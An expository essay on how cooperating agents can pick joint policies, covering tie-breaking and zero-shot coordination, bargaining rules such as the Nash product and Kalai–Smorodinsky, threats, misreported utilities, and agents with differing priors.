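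*Optimization Markets* describes a way to pay for such work. Someone posts a problem with a scoring method, a starting solution and a fund for rewards, and anyone who submits a better solution gets paid for the improvement. At $1 per point, raising the best score from 45 to 50 earns $5. In one design, everyone can see and build on the best solution so far. In another, solutions stay private and the best ones win prizes, as in Kaggle's machine learning competitions.

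A group choosing a joint policy would score each candidate by W. Checking a candidate takes little computation in small problems. If two agents each have ten possible observations, it means summing over 100 pairs of observations for each agent. In the long problems that Bernstein and colleagues study, their method for checking a candidate takes exponential time, because the number of possible observation sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Agents can estimate the score by simulation instead. If payoffs lie between 0 and 2, the average of 10,000 simulated plays has a standard error of at most 0.01.

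When scores are estimated, a candidate can win by overfitting to the sample. If solvers submitted a million equally good candidates and each was scored in a separate simulation with a standard error of 0.01, the luckiest would look about 0.05 better than it was. Kaggle reduces this problem by scoring entries on hidden data and limiting the number of submissions. *Optimization Markets* also warns that such a market has all the dangers of optimisation and of markets, and is suitable only where both are safe. Even exact scores only compare the candidates that were submitted, and a much better one might exist.

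When agents' interests conflict, an agent that finds a joint policy with a higher score but a lower payoff for itself will not report it unless the reward for doing so covers its loss.

### Ties

Even agents that agree on W and search perfectly can fail. If W is the sum of the drivers' utilities, the two asymmetric outcomes in Chicken tie at 3, so each driver can correctly conclude that it is optimal for itself to go Straight and the other to swerve. If each plays its part in the policy it found, both go Straight and get 0.

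A rule that favours equal payoffs would select the fair coin, but the drivers could still choose incompatible policies. The first driver can go Straight on heads or on tails, and both versions are worth 1.5 to each driver. If each driver adopts the version in which it goes Straight on heads, they crash on heads and both swerve on tails, so they always get 0. No choice of W can prevent this, because W depends only on expected utilities, which are the same for both versions. The drivers at least have no reason to disagree about which version to use, whereas under the sum rule they do, because one outcome gives the first driver 2 and the other gives it 1.

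*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the general problem that arises when a single planner replaces a group of agents with identical payoffs and chooses everyone's actions. The best achievable value stays the same, but if several joint actions are optimal, the planner's solution does not show which one each agent will pick when it chooses alone.

Researchers who train cooperative AI agents meet this problem when they pair agents from separate training runs, and they call the task zero-shot coordination. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with ten levers. Two agents each pull a lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The agents have no common labels for the levers, so they cannot agree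 on "the third lever from the left". If each picks one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and get an average reward of about 0.11. Both can identify the tenth lever, so they can be sure of 0.9 by pulling it.

An algorithm called other-play finds the tenth lever. It randomly relabels each agent's options in ways that leave the problem unchanged, and scores a joint policy by its average result across these relabelings. But Treutlein and colleagues show that several incompatible joint policies can also tie for the highest other-play score. They add a tie-breaking function that all the agents share and prove that the modified algorithm is optimal for the problem as earlier work posed it. They conclude that the problem was badly posed, because zero-shot coordination was meant to work without arbitrary conventions such as a shared tie-breaker.

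The joint-policy proposal can use an arbitrary convention to break ties, as long as the agents share it. For example, they could list all joint policies in a standard order and take the first one with the highest score. They would then have to agree on the convention and on a common way of writing policies down. When the tied policies favour different agents, the convention also decides who gets more.

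A public optimisation market would break ties too. Once the first driver has submitted "I go Straight, you swerve", the reverse is no improvement, so it does not replace the first submission. The first driver then gets 2 instead of 1 because they submitted first. A signal that arises during the game may be fairer, as the coin is. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) takes a related approach by letting agents coordinate on what they are both attending to.

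Agreement on a general method can nonetheless help a great deal. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as network design and learning rate, and used each to train agents on a cooperative game called Yokai. Agents from eleven of the versions learned to play well with their own training partners. Among those eleven, pairs of agents from different versions scored 4.85 on average, compared with 4.89 for pairs from separate runs of the same version, a difference well within the margin of error. The experiment covered one game and one method, and the agents had identical interests.

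Competent agents can fail at a joint task if they have no agreed method. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a task in which two players have to cross a bridge. The language models Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT 5.2 each devised a way of assigning roles that was incompatible with the other's.

### Approximate optima

In large problems the agents will rarely find an exact optimum, and near-ties are then as harmful as ties. Suppose the road slopes slightly, so that the total is 3.01 if the first driver goes Straight and 3 if the second does. An exact calculation has a unique answer, but if each driver estimates the totals by its own simulation, with an error of about 0.01, they can easily rank the two outcomes differently and crash. In the tiling puzzle, the agents can fail even if each has found a perfect solution, because half of one valid tiling may not fit half of another.

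A guarantee that both agents have found joint policies close to the best score is therefore of little use without a limit on how often the policies themselves differ. Suppose the first agent plays its part of f and the second plays its part of g. If g gives the second agent a different action from f in only 5% of cases, and payoffs range from 0 to 2, then neither agent's expected utility can differ from its value under f by more than 0.1. This bound assumes that only actual actions affect payoffs. It can fail with a predictor like Omega, because a difference between the policies in a situation that never arises can still greatly change payoffs.

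Agents can avoid the mismatch by running the same search program with the same random numbers for the same length of time, which puts them in the position of Dai's two copies. They can also take the top entry from a shared list of candidates, but then they have to agree on when the list closes. If one driver reads the list before a late improvement and another reads it afterwards, they may carry out different joint policies.

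## Scoring joint policies with social choice rules

Two drivers who run the same search and break ties the same way still need a rule W for the search to use, and their choice of W largely determines what each driver gets. Economists have studied such rules in bargaining theory since 1950. Four of them are natural candidates for W, and a small example shows how they differ.

Suppose two agents can choose among three joint policies. A is worth 10 to the first agent and 0 to the second, B is worth 6 and 3, and C is worth 0 and 4. The agents can also choose a lottery over the three. The disagreement point d, which is what the agents get if they fail to agree, is (0, 0).

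### Four rules

**The weighted sum** adds up the agents' expected utilities, each multiplied by a weight:

W = Σ wᵢ · EUᵢ

With equal weights, A scores 10, B scores 9 and C scores 4. The rule picks A, which gives the second agent nothing.

The best-known argument for this rule is a theorem from John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves sets out its three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first two are that each agent's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the group's preferences do too. The third is that if every agent finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and the group strictly prefers it if at least one agent does. A group that meets these conditions must rank lotteries by a weighted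 sum of its members' expected utilities. The agents must also assign the same probabilities, because the theorem breaks down when beliefs differ, as Pivato and Tchouante (2022) explain in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so a group could count the second agent's utility a thousandth as much as the first's and still meet all three conditions.

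**The Nash product** multiplies the agents' gains over the disagreement point:

W = Π (EUᵢ − dᵢ)

B scores 6 × 3 = 18, A and C score 0, and no lottery scores higher than B. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives this rule from four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal. If the problem is symmetric between the agents, they must get equal payoffs. Changing the units or zero point of an agent's utility must not change which outcome is chosen. Removing options other than the chosen one must not change the choice either.

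The example can be used to illustrate Nash's proof. The condition on units lets us divide the first agent's utilities by 6 and the second's by 3. A is then worth (1.67, 0), B is worth (1, 1) and C is worth (0, 1.33), so no option has a total above 2. We can enlarge this set of options to a symmetric one that still has no total above 2. In the larger problem, the first two conditions require (1, 1). B gives (1, 1) and was available in the original problem, so the condition on disappearing options requires the agents to choose B there too.

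**The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule** compares each agent's gain with the largest gain it could hope for. Let aᵢ be the most agent i can get from any option that leaves nobody below the disagreement point:

W = minᵢ (EUᵢ − dᵢ) / (aᵢ − dᵢ)

The agents' maximum gains here are 10 and 4. The rule picks a lottery with an 87% chance of B and a 13% chance of A, worth about 6.52 and 2.61, which gives each agent 65% of its maximum. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of four axioms. They kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced his last with the requirement that new options must not make an agent worse off if they leave the other agent's maximum unchanged.

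**Equal gains** looks only at the smallest gain:

W = minᵢ (EUᵢ − dᵢ)

It picks a lottery with a 57% chance of B and a 43% chance of C, worth about 3.43 to each agent. The rule needs a tie-break in some problems, because it scores (1, 1) and (5, 1) the same even though nobody loses from choosing the second. Its main attraction is that no agent loses when the group gains options. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the rule to larger groups whose members can also cooperate in smaller coalitions, and found that, given some other weak axioms, only rules of this family have that property.

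This property matters if the agents share the work of searching. Suppose the second agent discovers a joint policy D worth (10, 2.9). A lottery between C and D can now give the first agent the same 6 as B while giving the second 3.34 instead of 3. But the Nash product rule picks D, with a score of 29, so the second agent's payoff falls from 3 to 2.9 and it would do better by not revealing D. Revealing D would raise its payoff from 2.61 to 3.14 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and from 3.43 to 3.60 under equal gains.

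The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can also give an agent a reason to hide a joint policy it has found. If the agents know only about B and C, the first agent gets 4.8 and the second gets 3.2. If they also know about A, the first agent's maximum rises from 6 to 10 and the second agent's payoff drops to 2.61. Of the four rules, only equal gains never leaves an agent worse off for reporting a policy it has found.

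### Comparing utilities between agents

An agent's utility function describes its choices, and multiplying every value by ten leaves those choices unchanged. If the second agent's utilities are multiplied by ten, A, B and C are worth (10, 0), (6, 30) and (0, 40). The table gives each rule's choice before and after this change, with all payoffs in the original units.

| Rule | Original choice | Choice after rescaling |
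|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | (10, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Nash product | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.52, 2.61) | (6.52, 2.61) |
| Equal gains | (3.43, 3.43) | (8.82, 0.88) |

Multiplying the second agent's utilities by ten can switch the sum rule's choice from the first agent's favourite joint policy to the second's. The equal-gains rule shifts towards the first agent's favourite, because the second agent now seems to gain ten times as much from any deal and so needs a less favourable one to match the first agent's gain. Both rules depend on how a unit of one agent's utility compares with a unit of the other's, which the agents' choices don't determine.

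Nash points out that if each agent's utility is roughly proportional to money and the agents can pay each other, his solution gives them the same profit in money, which equal gains also recommends. Another rule, which Pivato and Tchouante call "relative utilitarian", rescales each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. In the example, B scores 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35, and A and C score 1 each. Multiplying the second agent's utilities by ten doesn't change these scores.

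But relative utilitarianism makes the choice depend on options that nobody wants. If we add a joint policy worth 0 to the first agent and −40 to the second, the second agent's scale runs from −40 to 4, and the difference between its best and worst results among A, B and C shrinks to a tenth of its former size or less. A now scores 1.91 and B only 1.58, so the group switches to A.

### Every Pareto-optimal choice maximises some weighted sum

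If the first agent's utility has a weight of 1 and the second's has a weight of w, A scores 10, B scores 6 + 3w and C scores 4w. A scores highest if w is below 4/3, B if w is between 4/3 and 6, and C if w is above 6. At exactly 4/3, A and B tie with each other and with every lottery between them, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice. At exactly 6, B and C tie with each other and with every lottery between them, including the equal-gains choice. So every choice the four rules recommend in this example also maximises a weighted sum.

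When lotteries are available, every Pareto-optimal point maximizes some weighted sum of the agents' payoffs. Demski's *Complete Class* gives the standard geometric argument. For two agents, the reachable payoffs form a region on a graph with one agent's payoff on each axis, and lotteries make this region convex. No reachable point lies above and to the right of a Pareto-optimal point. The area above and to the right is also convex, so a straight line can separate it from the reachable region. The slope of that line gives weights under which no reachable point scores higher than the Pareto-optimal one. With more than two agents, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

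The argument fails without lotteries. In an example adapted from Demski, two agents can choose only between options worth (2, 2), (10, 1) and (1, 10). Neither of the other options improves on (2, 2) for both agents, yet no weights give (2, 2) the highest weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, (2, 2) scores 2 and one of the others always scores at least 5.5. If the agents can toss a fair coin between those two, each can expect 5.5, so (2, 2) is no longer Pareto-optimal. Demski's numbers were payoffs to one agent in two possible worlds, but the mathematics is the same, with the agent's prior over worlds in place of the weights on people.

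For agents who want a Pareto-optimal outcome, then, the dispute over W is largely about weights. Harsanyi's group fixes its weights in advance and uses them in every problem. A group that uses the Nash product in effect sets its weights after looking at the options, in inverse proportion to each agent's gain, which gives 1/6 and 1/3 in the example. Weights alone do not always determine which policy to choose. At w = 4/3, a policy that gives the second agent nothing has the same weighted sum as one that gives it 3.

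### The case for the Nash product

Scott Garrabrant defends the Nash product by imagining someone who has to choose for a group without knowing which member they will turn out to be. A utilitarian would maximise average expected utility across the people they might be, and an egalitarian would maximise the expected utility of whoever does worst. Both need a common scale for people's utilities. Garrabrant has some idea how to choose the probability of being each person and the zero point of each person's utility, but no idea how to choose the scale.

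Garrabrant then observes that, if everyone can gain and lotteries are available, exactly one scaling of the utilities leads the utilitarian and the egalitarian to the same choice and gives everyone the same utility. In the example, this is the scaling from Nash's proof, which divides the first agent's utilities by 6 and the second's by 3. B then has both the highest total, 2, and the highest minimum, 1. So a group that cannot compare utilities can still pick the option on which utilitarians and egalitarians could agree. Garrabrant thinks one might want to use the Nash product for fairness even if utilities could be compared.

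In his argument, the probabilities of being each agent serve as weights. They enter the Nash product as exponents, and they hardly matter in the example, because B wins whenever the first agent's weight is between 25% and 60%. A more serious worry is that agreement between two rules on a scale is not evidence that the scale measures anything. This scale counts the first agent's 6 and the second agent's 3 equally just because B gives them those amounts. If the first gain were a life saved and the second a better lunch, the Nash product would still count them equally. That seems acceptable in a rule for agents who owe each other nothing, but much less so in a theory of what is good overall.

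Nash also supported his solution with a model of negotiation, alongside the axioms, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950). In a model described in Kıbrıs's *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (2008), two agents take turns proposing a division until one accepts. As they become more patient, the result approaches the Nash solution. An agent may therefore accept the Nash product because hard bargaining would get it about the same result, whether or not it thinks that result is fair.

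Utilitarians reply with Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that a group must break one of the three conditions if it does not use a weighted sum with fixed weights. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about what an AI acting for humanity should value, argues that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their own utility functions already reflect. Adding a term for equality can lead to a choice that everyone opposes.

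For example, two agents can either toss a fair coin for a prize worth 1 or take a certain 0.4 each. A rule that scores each final outcome by the worse-off agent's payoff gives 0 to both results of the toss and 0.4 to the certain option, so it chooses the certain option. Yet both agents prefer the toss, which has an expected value of 0.5 for each.

This is a strong objection to rules that score final outcomes, but it does not apply to the Nash product when the agents apply it to expected utilities. The toss then scores 0.25 and the certain option 0.16. Used this way, the Nash product violates the condition that the group's own preferences obey expected utility theory.

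Harsanyi's critics also object that the utilities in his theorem come from choices under risk and may not measure well-being. Greaves answers that "well-being" had no quantitative meaning precise enough for the utilities to fail to match. Agents looking for a joint policy don't have to settle that question, since they only need numbers that represent what each of them would choose.

### Why the group should score whole policies

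Suppose two agents want an indivisible prize worth 1 to each. If the first gets it with probability p, their expected utilities are p and 1 − p. The product of these is largest at p = ½, where it is 0.25, so a fair coin flip maximizes the Nash product. Nash noted that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

A lottery never has an advantage under the unweighted sum, so the coin scores no higher than giving the prize to the first agent. The economist Peter Diamond raised this as an objection to Harsanyi in 1967, arguing that a lottery surely makes some difference to how fairly the group has treated its members. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections* illustrates the problem with one kidney and two people who need it.

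Favouring the coin causes a problem after the toss. Suppose it lands heads, so the first agent wins. If the group then rescores its options given this result, handing over the prize is worth (1, 0), with a product of 0, while another toss still scores 0.25. So the group keeps tossing and never hands over the prize. Even if each toss destroyed a tenth of the prize's remaining value, another toss would always score higher than stopping.

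A group that scores whole policies from the prior avoids this problem. "Toss once and abide by the result" scores 0.25. "Toss again if the first agent wins" gives the first agent a 25% chance and the second a 75% chance, so it scores 0.1875. The group therefore adopts the first policy and follows it after the coin lands. The loser is in much the same position as an agent that pays Omega after seeing tails.

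Replacing the Nash product with a cleverer rule would not help. The independence axiom of expected utility theory implies that if a group is indifferent between two outcomes, it must also be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss that decides between them. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's prospects conflict with this axiom. A group that values fair lotteries must therefore give up independence, and if it also re-scores its options after every observation, it will reverse its own decisions. A group that uses a fixed weighted sum can re-score after every observation without this problem, because the result of the toss never gives it a reason to change its decision.

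Scoring whole policies can also make everyone better off than scoring each part of a game separately. Commenting on Udell's *Abadarian Trades* (2022), Tom Shlomi pointed out that agents can't just apply a bargaining rule to each part, since an agent may accept an unfair deal in one part for a better deal in another. Suppose two agents will receive one of two indivisible prizes, X or Y, with equal chances. Prize X is worth 9 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and prize Y is the reverse. If the agents wait to see which prize it is and then apply the Nash product, they toss a coin for it, and each expects 2.5. If they score whole policies in advance, they agree that the first agent gets X and the second gets Y, and each expects 4.5.

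When X comes up, the second agent gets nothing and has to trust that the first would have done the same if Y had come up. Shlomi notes that this is often quite difficult to verify. The gain from 2.5 to 4.5 is therefore available only to agents who can check one another's policies, or at least have good reason to trust them.

### Threats

All of these rules except the weighted sum depend on the disagreement point, which an agent may be able to change. *The Bargaining Problem* excludes this possibility by considering only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This condition rarely holds for agents choosing policies for a shared world.

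In the example with A, B and C, the first agent may also have an action that lowers the second agent's payoff by 3 and its own by 1. If it adopts the policy of taking this action when they fail to agree, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −3). The lottery that maximises the Nash product then has a 12.5% chance of A and an 87.5% chance of B, and gives the agents 6.5 and about 2.63. The first agent gains 0.5 from the threat without carrying it out. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (7.11, 2.16) and the equal-gains solution to about (5.14, 3.14), so under equal gains the first agent gains 1.71 from the threat.

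An updateless agent can make such a threat credible, as Alice did with Bob. But the second agent can adopt threats of its own, or a policy of ignoring the first agent's. If both make threats and negotiations fail, both carry out their threats. The agents choose these policies separately, before there is any joint policy, so the conflict the proposal was meant to resolve reappears in the choice of the disagreement point.

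Improving one's own fallback works as well as worsening the other agent's. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (Rachmilevitch, 2010) bases the rule partly on the condition that an agent should never lose when its own fallback improves. This condition is reasonable if fallbacks are fixed, but if agents can change them, an agent has a reason to spend resources on a fallback it hopes never to use.

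The unweighted sum ignores the disagreement point, so these tactics do not affect it. But ignoring that point can leave an agent worse off than it would be with no agreement, as Kıbrıs notes. If the second agent could get 1 on its own, the sum would still pick A and give that agent 0, so the agent would refuse to take part.

A bargaining rule could resist threats by setting the disagreement point at what the agents would get if none of them acted just to influence the bargain. The agents would then have to establish what each would have done without that motive, which is hard, and an agent could get around the rule by modifying itself to enjoy carrying out its threat. Diffractor has proposed a different bargaining rule, the ROSE value, which is meant to prevent agents from gaining by making threats.

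### Misreported utilities

The rules also depend on the agents' utilities, and an agent that can choose what to report has good reason to lie. Under the unweighted sum, the second agent can get the group to choose C, its favourite, by claiming to care ten times as much about everything. Under equal gains, it should instead understate its utilities. If it reports a tenth of their true values, the rule picks C with a probability of about 93% and B otherwise, which gives the second agent a true expected utility of 3.93 and the first 0.39.

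These lies don't work against the Nash product or Kalai–Smorodinsky, because changes of scale don't affect either rule, but other lies do work. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country that is negotiating to join the European Union and must agree with it on a tariff t, between 0 and 1, on the country's imports from the Union. The Union's utility is 1 − t, and the country's is √t, which makes it averse to risk. If both are honest, the Nash product sets the tariff at 1/3. If the country claims that its utility is t, as though it did not mind risk, the tariff rises to 1/2. The lie also works against Kalai–Smorodinsky, which sets the tariff at about 0.38 if both are honest.

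Crawford and Varian proved in 1979 that when two agents divide goods by maximizing the Nash product, and everyone knows how they rank the possible divisions, each does best to report as little risk aversion as it can, whatever the other reports. If there is only one good, they then split it equally.

Lying can do more damage when the agents stand to lose a good compromise. In the main example, the second agent could claim that B is worth only 1.7 to it instead of 3. The Nash product would then mix in some of C to compensate, and the second agent's true payoff would rise to about 3.13. But if it claimed that B was worth only 1, the Nash product would favor a coin toss between A and C over B. The agents would then get expected payoffs of 5 and 2, instead of the 6 and 3 they would have got if the second agent had been honest.

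Shlomi argues that every rule that produces Pareto-optimal outcomes is open to lies about utilities. He cites a theorem that the only rules immune to such lies are lotteries over procedures that either let one agent choose whatever it likes or restrict the group to two possible outcomes. If a coin flip decides which agent chooses, the outcome is A half the time and C the other half, so this rule too gives the agents 5 and 2 on average. Guaranteeing honesty in this case lowers the first agent's payoff by a sixth and the second's by a third.

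In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo raised the possibility that agents able to read one another's source code would not have to rely on reports. Shlomi replied that an agent could still rewrite its own utility function before the negotiation, or build a successor with more convenient preferences and send that instead. The others would then need to bargain with the agent as though it had its original preferences, or with the successor as though it had its creator's. Shlomi expected bargaining to go well if the agents could see one another's entire histories and all tried to bargain well.

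## Agents with different prior beliefs

All four rules for scoring joint policies take expected utilities as input, and expected utilities depend on a prior. If the agents have different priors, the obvious change is to calculate each agent's expected utility under its own prior, replacing P with Pᵢ in the formula for EUᵢ(f). The rules still work, but the joint policies they choose tend to contain bets between the agents.

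### A bet that both agents want

Suppose two agents have to divide one unit of some good, and each values a share in proportion to its size. Before they divide it, they will learn whether an event E has occurred. The first agent gives E a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2. Neither cares about E for its own sake.

An even split is worth 0.5 to each agent. Under another joint policy, the first agent gets everything if E occurs and the second gets everything if it doesn't. Each agent thinks it will win with probability 0.8, so each values this policy at 0.8. If failing to agree is worth 0 to both, the Nash product, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal gains all select this policy, and so does any weighted sum in which the first agent has between 20% and 80% of the total weight.

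Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what Pareto-optimal policies look like in general when beliefs differ. They consider a single machine that acts for two parties over several steps and remembers everything it has observed and done. The first part of their result uses the same geometry as before. Lotteries over policies make the reachable pairs of expected utilities convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

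w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂]

for some weights, where Eᵢ is an expectation under party i's own prior. The converse also holds if both weights are positive. With a weight of zero, the policy might waste something that the neglected party wants.

The second part describes what such a policy does at each step. Let h be the history so far, and let Pᵢ(h) be the probability that party i's prior gave to the observations in h, given the actions in h. The machine chooses the action a that maximises

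w₁ · P₁(h) · E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ · P₂(h) · E₂[U₂ | h, a].

Because the expectations depend on what the policy does later, this is a recursion that one solves backwards from the last step. The factor Pᵢ(h) gives more weight to the agent whose prior assigned a higher probability to the observations. In the example with equal starting weights, the first agent's weight after E is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the second's is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the first gets the unit.

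To prove this, Critch and Russell replace the two parties with a single agent and imagine a hidden coin that lands on 1 with probability w₁ and on 2 with probability w₂. If it lands on 1, the world works as the first party believes and only the first party's utility counts. If it lands on 2, the same holds for the second party. The expected utility of a policy in this problem is exactly the weighted sum above, so a Pareto-optimal policy is an ordinary optimal policy for one agent that is unsure how the coin landed. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule makes the probability that the coin landed on i proportional to wᵢ · Pᵢ(h). In an earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Critch acknowledges that the coin is a fiction and that tying facts about the world to what is worth pursuing looks like a type error. The parties themselves revise only their beliefs and keep their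 utilities.

The shift in priority can last. Suppose the agents have a new unit to divide on each of three days, and each day E occurs or not independently of the other days, with the same disagreement about its probability. If E occurs on the first two days, the first agent's weight is 16 times the second's. If E then does not occur on the third day, the ratio falls to 4, and the first agent still gets the third unit. Each agent expects to get 0.896 of that unit, which is the probability it assigns to the outcome it considers more likely occurring on at least two of the three days. With separate daily bets, each agent would expect only 0.8 of a unit a day, so both prefer the policy that carries the weights over from one day to the next.

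If the two priors are the same, P₁(h) always equals P₂(h). This common factor doesn't affect which action is best, so it drops out and leaves Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

A group whose members share a prior can safely re-score its options after every observation using a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities, but a group whose members have different priors can't. Critch and Russell show this with a cake that a robot will divide between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Giving the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green has an expected utility of 27 for each of them, while halving it gives each 20. If the robot instead looks at the cake first and then maximises a fixed weighted sum, it gives Alice everything when her share of the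 weight is above 2/3, gives Bob everything when it is below 1/3, and halves the cake when it is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, but no way of breaking the tie gives both of them 27.

For agents that act separately, the weighted sum still describes the Pareto-optimal joint policies, because that part of the theorem only needs lotteries. But the recursion assumes one actor that sees every observation, and agents with private observations face the harder team problem. The recursion also doesn't cover problems like counterfactual mugging. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* lists machines that others can copy or simulate among the cases it doesn't handle. The same paper points out that ignoring the second party is Pareto-optimal, so the agents still need a bargaining rule to choose the weights.

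### Holding the loser to the bet

Once E has occurred, the second agent has lost and would do better to reopen the division. If the first agent expects it to do so and to get half, the bet is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the first agent. An even split is worth 0.5, so the first agent refuses to bet. The gain from 0.5 to 0.8 is available only if both agents are bound before they learn whether E occurred.

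Updateless agents can bind themselves in this way. An updateless second agent hands over the unit because that policy was worth 0.8 under its prior. But an agent that keeps losing bets is learning that its prior was poor, whereas an agent that pays Omega still thinks the coin was fair. If E occurs on eight days out of ten, the first agent's weight grows to 4,096 times the second's. The second agent's prior gave this run of results a very low probability, so the possibility hardly affected its evaluation of the policy.

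Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small simulation of such a bet. A machine moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that moves fail 20% of the time. When every move succeeded, the machine first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. Under the second party's beliefs, eight successes in a row have a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the first party's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first party's weight fell to zero.

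The experiment also used 100 simulated continuations from each point to estimate how the losing party would judge its prospects. That party, which wanted goal 2, would have remained optimistic until the machine turned, when its expected reward fell sharply. Desai and colleagues recognise that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, and their theorem does not prevent it from doing so. Critch and Russell likewise say their approach could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties uphold the contract after its bets are settled.

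### Unanimity based on contradictory beliefs

The two agents value their shares of the bet at 0.8 each, a total of 1.6, but there is only one unit to divide, so at least one of them is too optimistic. If the true probability of E is p, the bet gives them p and 1 − p on average, and these can't both exceed 0.5. At p = 0.5, the bet harms Alice and Bob, because it gives each of them 15 on average, while sharing the cake would give each of them 20.

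Mongin calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, published in 2016). People may prefer the same option for incompatible reasons, and he argues that a group has no obligation to respect such a preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler make the same objection in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2001). Their example, as Qu describes it, is a duel that both parties want because each expects to benefit at the other's expense.

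The reason Harsanyi's theorem fails when beliefs differ is a formal counterpart of this objection. According to Pivato's summary, Mongin proved in 1995 that the group then can't respect its members' unanimous preferences between uncertain prospects. Under Critch's theorem the group does respect them, but it no longer has a stable set of values. In the one-unit example, a group with equal weights acts as though E had a probability of one half and the first agent's interests counted four times as much as the second's whenever E occurred. An outside observer would find it hard to say why E should make the first agent more important.

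Economists have proposed several weaker conditions. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require the group to respect unanimity only when the choice doesn't depend on beliefs its members disagree about. The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the group gives E a probability of 0.5, so it is indifferent between the bet and the even split of the unit, and it halves Alice and Bob's cake. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, require that a single belief could justify every agent's preference. No such belief exists for the bet, because it would have to put the probability of E both above and below one half. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* counts only agreement that holds under beliefs the group considers reasonable. According to *Reservation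 of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), the problem also arises for people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the group's score. A government that wants its citizens to fare well has good reason to disregard a preference for a duel. But the agents in the joint-policy proposal want a policy that each will accept, and each prefers the bet under its own prior. If the rule forbids the bet, both expect to gain by arranging it privately.

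But the agents should at least ask why they disagree. If the second agent has seen evidence against E, the first should treat the second's confidence as a reason to revise its own belief. Critch and Russell assume that this has already happened, so the parties know one another's beliefs and neither wants to revise its own further. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* also suggests that a party might accept a lower weight in return for information, but gives no procedure for such trades.

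An agent can also gain by misreporting its prior if the group uses the Nash product. Suppose the first agent claims to give E a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.8. The bet then appears to be worth only 0.4 to it, and the rule compensates by giving it the whole unit outright with probability 1/6 and holding the bet otherwise. By its true beliefs, the first agent's payoff rises from 0.8 to 0.83, while the second's falls to 0.67. One referee, in the reviews that the machine learning conference NIPS published of Desai and colleagues' *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), thought that the theorem removed the problem of misreporting because parties have an interest in supplying a model that predicts well, but that is too optimistic under the Nash product.

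### The veil of ignorance

Agents with different priors often come to agree as they learn, but a joint policy chosen from their priors still reflects their original disagreement. Suppose the first agent starts as though it had seen a coin land heads eight times and tails twice, and the second as though it had seen the reverse. They then watch 1,000 flips, 500 of them heads. The first now gives heads a probability of 50.3%, and the second 49.7%. An updateful pair would have almost no disagreement left to bet on. An updateless pair, choosing a joint policy from their priors, would have agreed to large bets on those 1,000 flips, because one expected about 800 heads and the other about 200.

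Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* compares UDT with moral theories based on what people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, where they set aside what they know about their own position. A single updateless agent coordinates with itself from behind such a veil, and its future versions can reasonably be assumed to share a prior because they are versions of one agent. Separate agents have no such reason to share one. In practice, people's beliefs are similar because they have spent a long time learning about the same world. If they set aside everything they learned, they lose the source of their agreement and have no way to make sure they are all behind the same veil.

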